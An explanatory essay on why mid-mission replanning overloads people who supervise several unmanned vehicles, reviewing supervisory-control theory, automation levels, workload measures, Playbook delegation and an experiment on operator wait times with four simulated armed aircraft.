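# Why constant replanning overloads the people who supervise unmanned vehicles

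## How one person supervises several unmanned vehicles

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or submarine with nobody aboard. Each one usually still needs at least one person to operate it from somewhere else. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations, notes that American civil rules forbid anyone to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave one operator per aircraft as the military minimum. Large aircraft need more people. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) counted three people at the controls of a Predator and a support staff many times that size.

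Armed forces and robotics researchers want to reverse this ratio, so that one person runs a group of vehicles. DARPA has demonstrated a version of this in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications down and no GPS. Nobody can steer several vehicles by hand at once, so software has to do the steering and detailed planning, while the person sets goals and occasionally steps in. This arrangement is called supervisory control, and the person is called the operator.

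A plan can become outdated when a target moves, a vehicle fails, or the orders change, so someone must decide whether it still holds. Reconsidering the plan counts as replanning even if the plan stays the same. Enough replanning can overload an operator who could comfortably watch the same vehicles carry out a fixed plan.

### The supervisor's five functions

The standard account of the operator's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The operator deals with the work only intermittently, and so can supervise more than one thing. An air traffic controller,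 for example, can handle many aircraft because the pilots fly them.

Sheridan divides the job into five functions, normally performed in a fixed order. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Instructing means entering that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automatic operation to switch tasks or deal with an emergency. Learning means using the experience to improve the next plan.

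Parts of this sequence repeat at different intervals. While monitoring, the operator looks, adjusts and looks again at very short intervals. Intervening leads back to instructing after a longer delay, because the operator must give the computer new orders. Learning leads back to planning only at long intervals. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini for the US Army Research Laboratory, places planning before the automation starts.

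Replanning upsets this timetable. When the mission changes midway, the operator must immediately plan and give instructions again while monitoring vehicles that are still moving. Work normally done in the quiet period before the mission now has to be done during its busiest part. The operator must also replan with incomplete information because, as Sheridan and Hennessy observe, nobody supervising a complex, partly autonomous system can be aware of everything that happens in it.

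### Which tasks, and which vehicle

Not every change has to reach the operator. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) used a simulator in which one person commands air, sea and land vehicles that search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The simulator's plan has two levels. The strategic plan is the list of tasks the operator has approved, such as searching an area or continuing to track a target. The tactical plan assigns each task to a vehicle.

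In this system, the vehicles' own software divides the approved tasks among them, and the operator never assigns a task to an individual vehicle. Two vehicles may swap tasks without anyone's approval, provided the swap doesn't make the overall plan worse. If the link to the operator drops out, the vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved.

Software now does this kind of repair very quickly. In a test of *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising fleets of robots, the planner revised the fleet's assignments 12 times in about three minutes, over a mission that grew to 32 tasks and 482 subtasks. A revision took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most. Those figures cover only the computation, not the time the operator spent deciding to cancel a task or raise a priority. When two commands conflicted, the system had to show the operator the conflict and prompt them to choose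 which one to carry out.

Software can make some repairs to a plan without human judgment, such as choosing a new meeting point or time when a drone is late. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) paired a simulated drone with a ground vehicle that recharged it, and made the drone fly 15 percent slower than the planner assumed. The planner kept 10 of the drone's 100 seconds of flying time in reserve. The rate of violations of that reserve was 83 percent with a fixed plan, and 20 percent when the software replanned every time an action ran past its planned end.

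Clare and colleagues leave the strategic plan to the operator because ranking tasks and interpreting camera imagery take human judgment, and because automated planners are brittle, meaning that they fail when something their designers left out turns out to matter. Some systems also give the operator control over individual vehicles. The operator of *HECTOR* can pull a particular robot off one job and send it to another. In the simulator that Mitchell and colleagues built, the operator edits the targets and waypoints of each aircraft, so the same person handles both levels of the plan.

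### One replanning event from start to finish

In the missions Mitchell and colleagues simulated, a new plan was needed when a new target appeared or a target was reassigned to a different mission, when a threat area appeared or became inactive, when an order added or cancelled a post-strike inspection of a target, or when a system failure sent an aircraft home early.

In the simulator that Clare and colleagues used, an operator might be studying camera imagery to decide whether an object is hostile when a vehicle elsewhere on the map finds a new target. The automated planner then produces a schedule that scores better than the current one. A button turns green and a tone sounds in the operator's headphones. This signal is called a replan prompt.

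The operator has to notice it. A light and a tone make that fairly easy, though a person absorbed in one task is less sensitive to outside signals. Without an alert, people miss a great deal. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. The pilots were following a flight plan rather than supervising several vehicles, so the figure is only a rough guide to what supervisors would miss.

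Next the operator has to recall where each vehicle is, what it is doing and what it is due to do next. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness and divide it into three levels. The lowest is perception, where the operator notices elements of the scene, such as a new target in the north. The second is comprehension, where the operator understands that the nearest vehicle is already tracking a hostile target. The highest is projection, where the operator foresees that diverting this vehicle will let the hostile target escape. The operator needs all three levels to judge a proposed plan, because a plan is a claim about the future.

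The operator then judges the proposed schedule on a screen that shows it beside the current one. Reading the schedule is easier than understanding why the planner prefers it. In a DARPA program on controlling large teams of aircraft, which Mitchell and colleagues describe, Roth and others found that people could understand the automation's plans but not the reasoning behind them. As a result, they could not tell how good a plan was or what would happen if they changed it.

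The operator can then accept the plan, reject it or try to modify it by hand. Modifying takes longest, because the operator has to work out an alternative and then express it in commands the software can use. Clare and colleagues rightly count all three as replanning, because even an operator who rejects a plan has already done the work of noticing, recalling and judging.

Last, the operator goes back to the imagery. The object may have moved, and the operator has to reconstruct any half-formed conclusions about it. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Cummings in which instant messages drew operators away from supervising missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they returned. They also note, following the psychologist Donald Norman, that interruptions are most disruptive while a person is forming a plan or evaluating an outcome. Replanning consists largely of those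 two activities, so a second prompt or a question from headquarters is especially disruptive while the operator is comparing schedules.

Other vehicles may need the operator in the meantime. The time they spend needing attention and not advancing the mission is called wait time. It helps determine the fan-out, which is the number of vehicles one operator can keep working at an acceptable level.

### Advice, consent and veto

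How much a replan demands of the operator also depends on what the software may do without the operator's response. This is usually rated on the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything without human input.

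Three levels in the middle matter most for replanning. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, which the operator must then carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which researchers call management by consent. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, which is called management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues built a version of level 6 in which a box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired its weapon, and the operator could stop the action.

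When the operator is busy with something else, a new plan waits under advice or consent but goes ahead unexamined under a veto. Consent therefore requires the operator's time for every proposal, while a veto saves that time at the risk that the computer is wrong when no one is checking. Airline pilots in a survey by Olson and Sarter, summarized by Chen and colleagues, mostly preferred to give consent, but preferred a veto under pressure and heavy workload. Consent does not guarantee scrutiny, however. In a later simulation by the same researchers, pilots short of time often had difficulty detecting conflicts in a plan before they approved it.

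The scale is a rough tool. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, according to a paper on the STS Roundtable website that quotes him. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a higher level does not simply reduce the operator's work. An operator with an automated planner judges schedules instead of drawing routes, which can be harder.

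### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity to do them. Experimenters can't measure it directly, so they rely on three indirect measures.

Utilization is the share of time in which the operator is busy:

utilization = busy time ÷ total time

Clare and colleagues counted an operator as busy when creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, exchanging chat messages or comparing schedules. Utilization is the share of a session spent on this work. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the ceiling for an operator's interaction time at 70 percent, which would be ten and a half minutes in one of Clare's 15-minute sessions. A computer can log utilization, but the measure leaves out time spent watching the map, so an operator who stares at it trying to work out what each vehicle is doing counts as idle.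 That effort is a large part of the work that replanning creates. The measure also gives a minute of routine chat the same weight as a minute spent deciding whether a target is hostile.

Researchers can measure workload by asking operators to rate it. The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. Mitchell and colleagues used it without the physical scale after each 30-minute session. One score for half an hour cannot show that two minutes of it were unmanageable. A low rating can also mean that the operator has accepted worse performance. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and others in which management by exception lowered people's reported workload while their performance got worse.

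The remaining method gives the operator a secondary task and times the response. In the four-aircraft simulator, a commander sent questions in a chat window about every two minutes. Each could be answered in four keystrokes or fewer. Supervising the aircraft took priority, so a slow reply suggested that the operator had no capacity to spare. It might also mean that the question was hard, or that the operator had sensibly left it. This method checks the operator's spare capacity only every couple of minutes, and each question interrupts the operator.

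None of these measures captures situation awareness, which can change while workload stays the same. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people monitor autonomous ground and air vehicles and found that adding touch cues raised their awareness ratings without raising their NASA-TLX scores. Awareness is no easier to measure than workload. Mitchell and colleagues tried two measures, the accuracy of the chat answers and ratings by an expert observer. The two gave inconsistent results, and the team kept the observer's ratings. Those ratings depended partly on how many targets the operator had missed through inattention and how many replans the operator had completed, so they partly measured performance.

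## Why automated planners need detailed instructions

A squadron commander can announce a ground attack mission to a room of pilots and leave most of the details to them. The pilots know which phases such a mission has, which equipment suits it, roughly how long it takes and which decisions they will make in the air. An automated planner needs all of this written down in a form that software can use.

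Christopher Miller's *Trust and Delegation* (2014) uses the word "backplane" for the rules, conventions and priorities that people take for granted when they give each other orders. In American football, for example, a captain who calls a long pass doesn't have to tell his team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed. Software has no such background. If designers tried to supply all of it, they would have to foresee every contingency, and giving an instruction would turn into programming.

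Unmanned vehicles already have a little of this background knowledge built in. For example, a drone that loses its control signal flies back to a set point, and many systems alert the operator when they have just enough fuel left to get home. The operator or someone who prepared the software must supply everything else that matters to the mission.

### A shared hierarchy of tasks

Miller's answer is Playbook, which he developed with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others. It works like a sports team's playbook: the team learns its plays in practice, so the captain only has to call one by name during the game. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a version for a DARPA program that aimed to let one person control five or more armed drones in a realistic simulation.

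The operator and the planner work from the same written model of the tasks, arranged in levels. The model records which tasks are compulsory, which are optional, which can replace each other and which must come first. In a simplified example, the top level is "perform mission", and the operator has to choose a combat air patrol, an air attack or a ground attack. A ground attack must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses with artillery, a decoy or an extra attack. Flying in begins with takeoff, after which the aircraft may assemble before heading for the objective.

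The operator never needs to see the actions at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as setting the flaps. The lowest level the operator can access is usually higher, perhaps at "move to position".

Above that limit, the operator can give orders at any level, and the software plans everything below it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a photography mission called "overfly target". The operator can order the whole mission and let the software find an aircraft, plan a route and take the picture. They can also order the steps separately, starting with "achieve airborne" and "fly to target", or send the aircraft from one waypoint to the next.

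Besides choosing the task, the operator must specify which aircraft and other resources the software may use and how much it may decide without approval. These permissions can differ from step to step. An operator might insist on approving the choice of aircraft, leave the route entirely to the software, and allow it only to make recommendations about the photograph. Miller's early versions of Playbook simplified this by having the software submit its plan for approval, sometimes while already carrying it out.

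### What a play contains

A play is a named task together with the range of methods that count as doing it. It has a goal, a set of subtasks with their order and alternatives, and blanks for details such as the location. When the operator calls the play, the software may use any method in that range, but not one outside it, even if that method would reach the same goal. In football, a team that runs the ball when the called play is a long pass has not carried out the play, even if it gains as many yards.

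Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes how an operator would set up a mission called "airfield denial". The operator picks the play from a menu and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by pointing at a map. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and let the planner work out the rest, or go on to specify the aircraft, the formation or individual waypoints. If the instructions cannot be carried out, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports the problem.

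In the extreme case, five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The plan was still very detailed, but most of the detail came from the task model the designers had built beforehand and from the planner's calculations.

Instructions can be too detailed. Miller and colleagues imagine a mission plan that sets an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second. Nobody can know the right setting until just before the aircraft needs it, so such a plan would be out of date before takeoff. Playbook leaves these adjustments to separate software that runs during the flight. The operator's time is better spent specifying details that matter to the mission and that the software cannot determine.

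### Five kinds of delegation

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction that a person can give to automation. The examples below are partly his.

| The operator gives | Example | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of use | Reach the goal by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
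| A prohibition | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the forbidden action or state and choose freely among the rest |
| A stipulation | Meet at this rendezvous point | Include the required action or state and choose the rest |
| A policy | Tracking targets matters more than saving fuel | Weigh the options by the stated values and pick the best |

The operator can combine plans, stipulations and prohibitions. For instance, the airfield mission above combines a plan with four stipulations, and a prohibition could rule out one of the routes.

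The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when conditions change. If a route closes, software with a goal can look for another way to reach it, but software with a plan is supposed to keep following it, so someone has to notice when the plan no longer serves its purpose. Miller wanted a real-time Playbook to detect this and warn the operator when equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action made success unlikely. The prototypes he describes accepted only plans and stipulations, and adding goals would have required changes to the task model.

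A policy suits circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Miller's group built a separate policy-based system for military communications, in which a commander assigns values to different requests for network capacity. In one example, requests for weather information get a value of 0.2, but a reconnaissance task's request for weather data from one particular satellite, sent to one particular division, gets 0.8. The software checks the commander's statements in order, normally from most to least specific, and applies the first that matches.

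If the commander forgot the second statement, the software, working as designed, would give the reconnaissance team's request 0.2 and leave it waiting behind less urgent traffic. Someone would have to notice the delay and add the exception during the mission.

### Choosing a plan by formula

Most automated planners have a built-in policy in the form of an objective function, the formula the planner uses to score candidate plans. The designers choose the variables in the formula and usually fix how much each one counts.

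Suppose a planner scores plans for a group of search drones on two variables:

score = (area weight × share of area covered) + (tracking weight × share of targets tracked)

The two weights add up to 1. The planner has found two plans:

| | Area covered | Targets tracked | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

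Given the same drones, targets and two plans, the planner chooses A when the weights are equal and B when tracking counts four times as much as area. The choice changes when the area weight falls below 0.4.

If headquarters then orders the operator not to lose any targets but the weights stay equal, the planner will still score A above B. In the simulator from the previous section, a replan prompt appears when a new plan scores at least 5 percent better than the current one. With equal weights, A scores almost 8 percent better than B. An operator who chose B would therefore get a prompt to replace it with A, which they had just rejected, and could lose time dealing with the prompt.

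Changing the weights would solve that problem, but it would not help if plan B sent a drone low over a hospital, because the formula has no variable for hospitals. The planner is brittle because it can weigh only the variables that its designers chose. The operator would have to spot the hospital and either reject the plan or find an indirect way to steer the drone elsewhere.

People often care about more than the formula includes. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned missions for several drones. The instructions encouraged them to hit valuable targets in as little time as possible. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let people change the formula's weights. But the participants said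 afterwards that they had also considered other things and had set their own limits on risk, which at least partly explains why their plans scored worse on the official measures. It is impossible to say whether those plans were actually better, and six people is a very small sample.

### Letting operators change the formula

Clare and colleagues tested whether operators do better when they can change the objective function during a mission. They used the simulator described earlier, with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. The 30 participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience.

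The planner could prioritize covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group of ten worked with a fixed formula. A second group used radio buttons to choose one priority at a time, and a third used checkboxes to choose any combination. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 and unselected priorities had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission.

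Each person ran two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with new orders every five minutes. The changing orders began with searching as much ground as possible, prohibited any attack during the first ten minutes, and ended with destroying all hostile targets.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. They covered about as much ground, found and tracked about as many targets, and destroyed about as many hostile ones. This is surprising because the people with the fixed formula could not adjust it when their orders changed. They could still create search tasks and try out changes to the schedule, which may have made up for the wrong weights.

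Situation awareness did improve, though the results differed slightly between the two measures. Operators had to relabel certain unknown targets when intelligence messages revealed whether they were friendly or hostile, and both groups with adjustable formulas did this more accurately than the group with the fixed one. The checkbox group also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the radio-button group, but its advantage over the fixed group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

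The evidence for spare capacity is weaker. Clare and colleagues timed how quickly people responded to messages and to requests for new search tasks. The groups responded equally fast when the orders stayed the same. When the orders changed, the checkbox group was faster than the fixed group on two of the four occasions, and the radio-button group was faster than the fixed group on one. The groups did not differ in utilization or in how busy they rated themselves. At most, these results show that the extra controls did not make the operators measurably busier.

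The paper's summary also credits the checkboxes with "fewer interventions", but this is true only in comparison with the radio buttons. Checkbox users changed the formula an average of 12.4 times per mission, or about once every 97 seconds. Radio-button users changed it 28.3 times, or about once every 42 seconds. The fixed group had no formula to change, so adjustable weights gave people an extra job. An operator with checkboxes who wanted to track targets and save fuel could tick two boxes, while one with radio buttons had to switch back and forth.

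In the mission with changing orders, the people using radio buttons found the most targets during the first five minutes, when searching was the overriding priority. But three of the ten also destroyed hostile targets during the first ten minutes, against their orders, which nobody in the other groups did. The planner could not have done this alone, since the operator had to approve every weapon launch. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant adjustments created more chances for error, although they also mention inexperience, poor training and the design of the system. Three people are too few to support any one explanation strongly.

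Checkbox users were the most confident and rated their own performance highest, but they were not significantly happier with the planner's plans. One of them complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." An operator can change the weights without knowing why the planner left a vehicle idle or what else went into the decision.

### Detail before the mission or corrections during it

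Operators can give the planner detailed instructions in the quiet period before the mission, or they can leave out the detail and correct its plans later. Some of the early detail will turn out to be wrong or unnecessary. Late corrections deal only with problems that arise, but operators have to make them when they are busiest.

A single order can involve the same trade-off. Miller and colleagues describe a pilot who tells an unmanned aircraft to "reconnoiter" an area. The order takes a moment to give, and the aircraft may then choose any route and speed. If the pilot dislikes the route, they have to interrupt their own flying to say so. A fuller order would have taken longer to give but might have made the correction unnecessary. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that commands become less sensitive as they become faster to give.

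How the operator can express an order also matters. The radio buttons in the experiment were quick to use, but operators could not express two priorities at once with them and had to make repeated adjustments instead.

Plays prepared in advance seem to solve this problem. Designers and commanders can work out the details when they have time and store them under a name, so that the operator can call them up in seconds. Miller and colleagues compare this to a basketball team that develops plays in the locker room, adjusts them during a time-out and calls them on the court. The same play can also be reused in many missions.

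This is a good argument for plays, but it shows only that they move the work of specifying details to a better time and spread it over many missions, not that they remove it. Miller claims no more than that. He writes that delegation "is not a panacea" and compares badly designed automation to a poorly trained subordinate who causes more work than they save.

Experiments support plays that suit the task. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of young men share a group of simulated drones. Their most important job was to deal with high-value targets, but they also had to track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. They worked entirely by hand, with tools for managing the cameras, or with plays that controlled the flying and the cameras together, for example to watch a road. They were more accurate with plays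 and scored highest overall.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of having plays, because the play condition also automated more of the work than the other two. Some of the improvement may have come from having less to do. All twelve participants played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone before. Fern and colleagues expected the value of a play to depend on how well it suited the task. Their result is good evidence that a fitting play helps, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the situation changes and the prepared plays no longer fit.

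### When no play fits

In one of Miller's examples, an operator orders an airfield-denial mission for a drone that is already circling. The standard play begins with takeoff. A human pilot would simply skip that step, but the software needs a rule for recognizing that it has already happened. Miller listed this among the unsolved problems in adapting Playbook from planning before a mission to giving orders during one.

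The takeoff problem is easy to foresee and fix, but others are harder. If a refugee column appears on the road that a drone is watching, the operator may want to keep the military vehicles in view while keeping the aircraft well away from the civilians. The library may have plays for watching a road and for following a vehicle, but they might not include that restriction. The operator can use the play that fits better and accept the risk, add a prohibition if the interface allows it, or build the task from smaller steps. The last two options require the operator to specify details during the mission, which the play was supposed to make unnecessary.

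Playbook reduces this problem by letting the operator move down the hierarchy and change only the part that doesn't fit. An operator who dislikes the route can set new waypoints and leave the photography alone. This works as long as the hierarchy contains the parts the operator needs. In the early prototype, operators could not create a new top-level play because Miller's team had not yet built that feature.

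Clare and colleagues suspect that choosing from prepared plays is too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. That criticism is fair for a small library of plays with few adjustable parts, but it seems too strong for the whole approach, given how much of a play the operator can adjust. Operators who rely on plays may also lose practice at giving detailed orders, or may call a familiar play because it is available when another response would be better.

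Plays do not avoid the trade-off when conditions change in ways their designers did not expect. The operator still has to recognize the unusual event while the software carries out a play that looks normal. But plays can reduce the total work if most events are ordinary. In a later field trial, a commander used plays to direct a swarm of 100 robots, which would have been hopeless with individual instructions.

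### Giving orders in ordinary language

One way to shorten the operator's instructions is to let the software pick the play. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) includes this among eight levels of automation for a fleet of uncrewed boats. At the level named "play delegation", the operator supplies goals and constraints, the software selects a prepared play, and the operator has a limited time to veto it. Unlike in Miller's version, where the operator chooses the play and knows why, the operator here has to work out whether the software's choice is right before the time runs out.

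The study did not test that level. Two naval experts tried interfaces for the levels on either side of it, and neither level was the clear favorite. Two more experts then judged a design that combined those two levels. Routine maneuvers went ahead automatically, while critical actions waited for approval or for a visible countdown to expire. The paper lists lower workload as an expected advantage, but the preferences of four experts cannot show that the design reduces workload.

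Language models offer another way to shorten instructions, because an operator could type or say what they want. In *GURU*, the language model translates the operator's intent into a formal internal language. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and validated software, such as a physics simulation or a collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the decision. The operator sets the goals and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

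This design still needs detailed instructions, because somebody has to write the fixed limits, which are prohibitions in Miller's sense. The rules engine can only block an action that breaks one of these limits, so it will allow a flight over a hospital if nobody has written a rule against it. The paper comes from the company that built the system, and its main evidence concerns engineering simulations and space operations, so it offers little evidence about how operators would cope with several vehicles.

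Language models might still reduce the work of giving detailed instructions. They are trained on a great deal of ordinary human text, so they may be able to supply some of the background that Miller says machines lack. If an operator told a model to keep an eye on the northern road, it could reasonably infer that the drone should stay within camera range and return before it runs out of fuel. The operator would not have to find the right menu or fill in every blank.

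But the order does not specify how much of the road to watch, or whether the drone should leave it to follow a suspicious car. The model has to take up the operator's time with questions or make guesses that need checking. A wrong guess may also be harder to notice than an empty box on a form, because the finished plan can look complete. Having a second language model check the plan may not solve this because, as *GURU* points out, it may share the first model's blind spots.

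Checking a plan could still be much less work than specifying one. An operator can quickly see that a route crosses the wrong valley, but may need several minutes to draw a good route by hand. Operators would have more trouble noticing that the planner has given tracking too little weight or left out something important. Instructions in ordinary language would therefore probably save the most time on tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

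The claim that language models remove the work of giving planners detailed instructions is still unproven, and it is at least as likely that much of that work moves to checking the resulting plans. An experiment could settle this by having people direct the same vehicles through menus and through ordinary language, and measuring their workload both while they give the orders and while they check the plans. Studies of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and measurements of workload are even harder to find.

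## Four aircraft and a changing list of targets

Good instructions before a mission do not protect an operator from changes during it. In a 2005 experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave people a complete, workable plan for four armed aircraft, then disrupted it either 7 or 13 times in half an hour. They measured how long the aircraft waited for the operator and sorted that time by cause, which gives some idea of where delays arise when a plan changes.

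### The mission

Each session simulated an attack on enemy air defenses, with 19 targets to destroy. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike to fit the mission into 30 minutes. If nothing changed, every aircraft would reach each of its targets 30 seconds early, and the operator only had to give the orders on time. The operator had 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it. After some strikes, the aircraft stayed another 45 seconds to photograph the damage.

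An aircraft that reached an active target circled over it until it attacked or the operator sent it on. If the operator missed the firing window and forgot about the aircraft, it kept circling while the deadlines for its other targets passed.

In the session with 7 replanning events, the events came one at a time, about three minutes apart. In the session with 13, they came in groups about three minutes apart, and some groups had two or three events within 60 seconds. When a new target appeared, for example, the operator had to choose an aircraft, add the target to its list and check that the detour would not make the aircraft late for the targets that followed.

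Twelve people took part, ten of them men. Nine were officer cadets or serving Air Force officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated a drone more advanced than an ordinary remote-controlled plane. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard. Everyone then did both sessions, in an order that varied from person to person.

The researchers also compared four displays, with three people using each. The levels in the table are those of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

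| Display | Level | What the operator had |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | Deadlines and arrival times for each aircraft, as text |
| Timeline | 2 | The same information as colored bars covering the next 15 minutes |
| Timeline with warnings | 4 | Highlighting of busy periods ahead, and advice on which target to delay |
| Timeline with automatic firing | 6 | Software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it |

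### Three kinds of waiting

The researchers counted an aircraft as waiting when, for example, it circled over a target after the deadline, flew through a threat area or attacked a target that was no longer in the orders. They divided this wait time into three kinds.

Interaction wait time is the time an aircraft waits while the operator deals with it, for example by working out a route away from a threat. Queue wait time is the time it waits because the operator is busy with another aircraft. The remaining kind, wait time due to lost situation awareness, occurs when the operator does not realize that the aircraft needs attention.

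Suppose that three aircraft need help at the same moment. The operator spends 20 seconds on the first and then 10 seconds on the second, which has spent 20 seconds in the queue. The operator notices the third only after 90 seconds and takes 10 seconds to deal with it. Adding up the waits of all three aircraft gives:

40 seconds of interaction + 20 seconds of queue + 90 seconds of lost awareness = 150 seconds

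Mitchell and colleagues count overlapping waiting time only once. Their total for this example would be 100 seconds, the time during which at least one aircraft was waiting.

Nobody can observe lost awareness directly, so the researchers assumed that operators were attending to whichever aircraft they had selected on screen, and reconstructed the rest from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. If an aircraft waited while the operator was busy with another, and the operator then turned to it promptly, the researchers called the delay a queue. They generally counted any other time an aircraft waited without the operator's attention as lost awareness. An operator who knew that an aircraft was stranded, but left it for several minutes to save the other three, would therefore probably have been counted as unaware of it.

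### Where the time went

On average, at least one aircraft was waiting for a total of 346 seconds, or almost six minutes, in each 30-minute session. Waiting due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. Waiting due to lost awareness varied widely between people, from 10 seconds in one session to 831 in another.

The table breaks down the waiting in the two kinds of session. Each interaction share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra replanning had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

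| Kind of waiting | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events | p-value for change in waiting time | Correlation with performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 32% | 17% | 0.170 | −0.255 |
| Queue | 5% | 11% | 0.001 | −0.593 |
| Lost awareness | 63% | 72% | 0.001 | −0.894 |

More replanning did not significantly lengthen the interaction waits, although almost twice as many events should mean more work on the aircraft, and Mitchell and colleagues had predicted an increase. This may be because interaction wait time leaves out much of that work. If an operator takes a cancelled target off an aircraft's list before the aircraft gets there, the operator has replanned but the aircraft has never waited. Overloaded operators may also have failed to get round to some aircraft, so that the delay counted as lost awareness instead. With only 12 people, the test could easily have missed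 a moderate increase.

The other two kinds of waiting did grow. Lost awareness accounted for the largest share of the waiting in both sessions. Its share rose from 63 to 72 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). Interaction and queue waits happened more often, but waits due to lost awareness lasted much longer on average.

This suggests that most of the delay a changed plan causes does not come from the work of changing it. While the operator reads a new order and redraws a route, the other three aircraft fly on, and what the operator knows about them goes out of date. Faster ways of entering commands would reduce only a small part of the delay. In the sessions with 13 events, eliminating every interaction wait would have removed about 17 percent of the waiting, plus some of the waiting in queues. But the researchers did not trace each wait to the event that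 caused it, so the experiment cannot show how often an operator neglected one aircraft because of a replan for another.

The correlation between lost awareness and the performance score was −0.894, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is weaker support for the same conclusion than it appears, because the two measures partly count the same errors. A missed target lowered the operator's score and also added 30 seconds of waiting, while a missed photograph lowered the score and added 45 seconds.

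The number of missed targets is easier to interpret. The report's counts of misses for each target give an average of 1.2 missed targets per person out of 19 with 7 events, and 5 with 13. With 7 events, most of the misses involved one high-priority target, which nine of the 12 people failed to destroy. With 13 events, the misses were spread across the mission, and 17 of the 19 targets were missed by at least one operator.

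Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will always be a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are, because automation cannot entirely prevent people from losing awareness. They also add waiting time to a formula for estimating that limit. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because everyone supervised four aircraft. Automation seems to have helped more than their argument suggests. People whose aircraft fired automatically had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch the map. They had less total waiting time than people with the table (p = 0.022), and the observer's ratings suggest they understood the current situation better.

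### When operators could not keep up

Some operators became so overloaded that they could no longer manage all four aircraft, but only in the sessions with 13 events. With 7 events, the pauses were long enough for people to recover.

After a new target appeared, one operator lost track of where his second aircraft should go, tried several wrong routes and gave up on its targets. The aircraft circled for more than seven minutes and missed its three remaining targets, while he kept two of the others close to their ideal paths. Another operator tried to manage all four aircraft at once. He left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed, left another circling for several minutes and then sent it through a threat area, and missed targets with the other two. His performance improved once he stopped trying to reach targets with the first aircraft.

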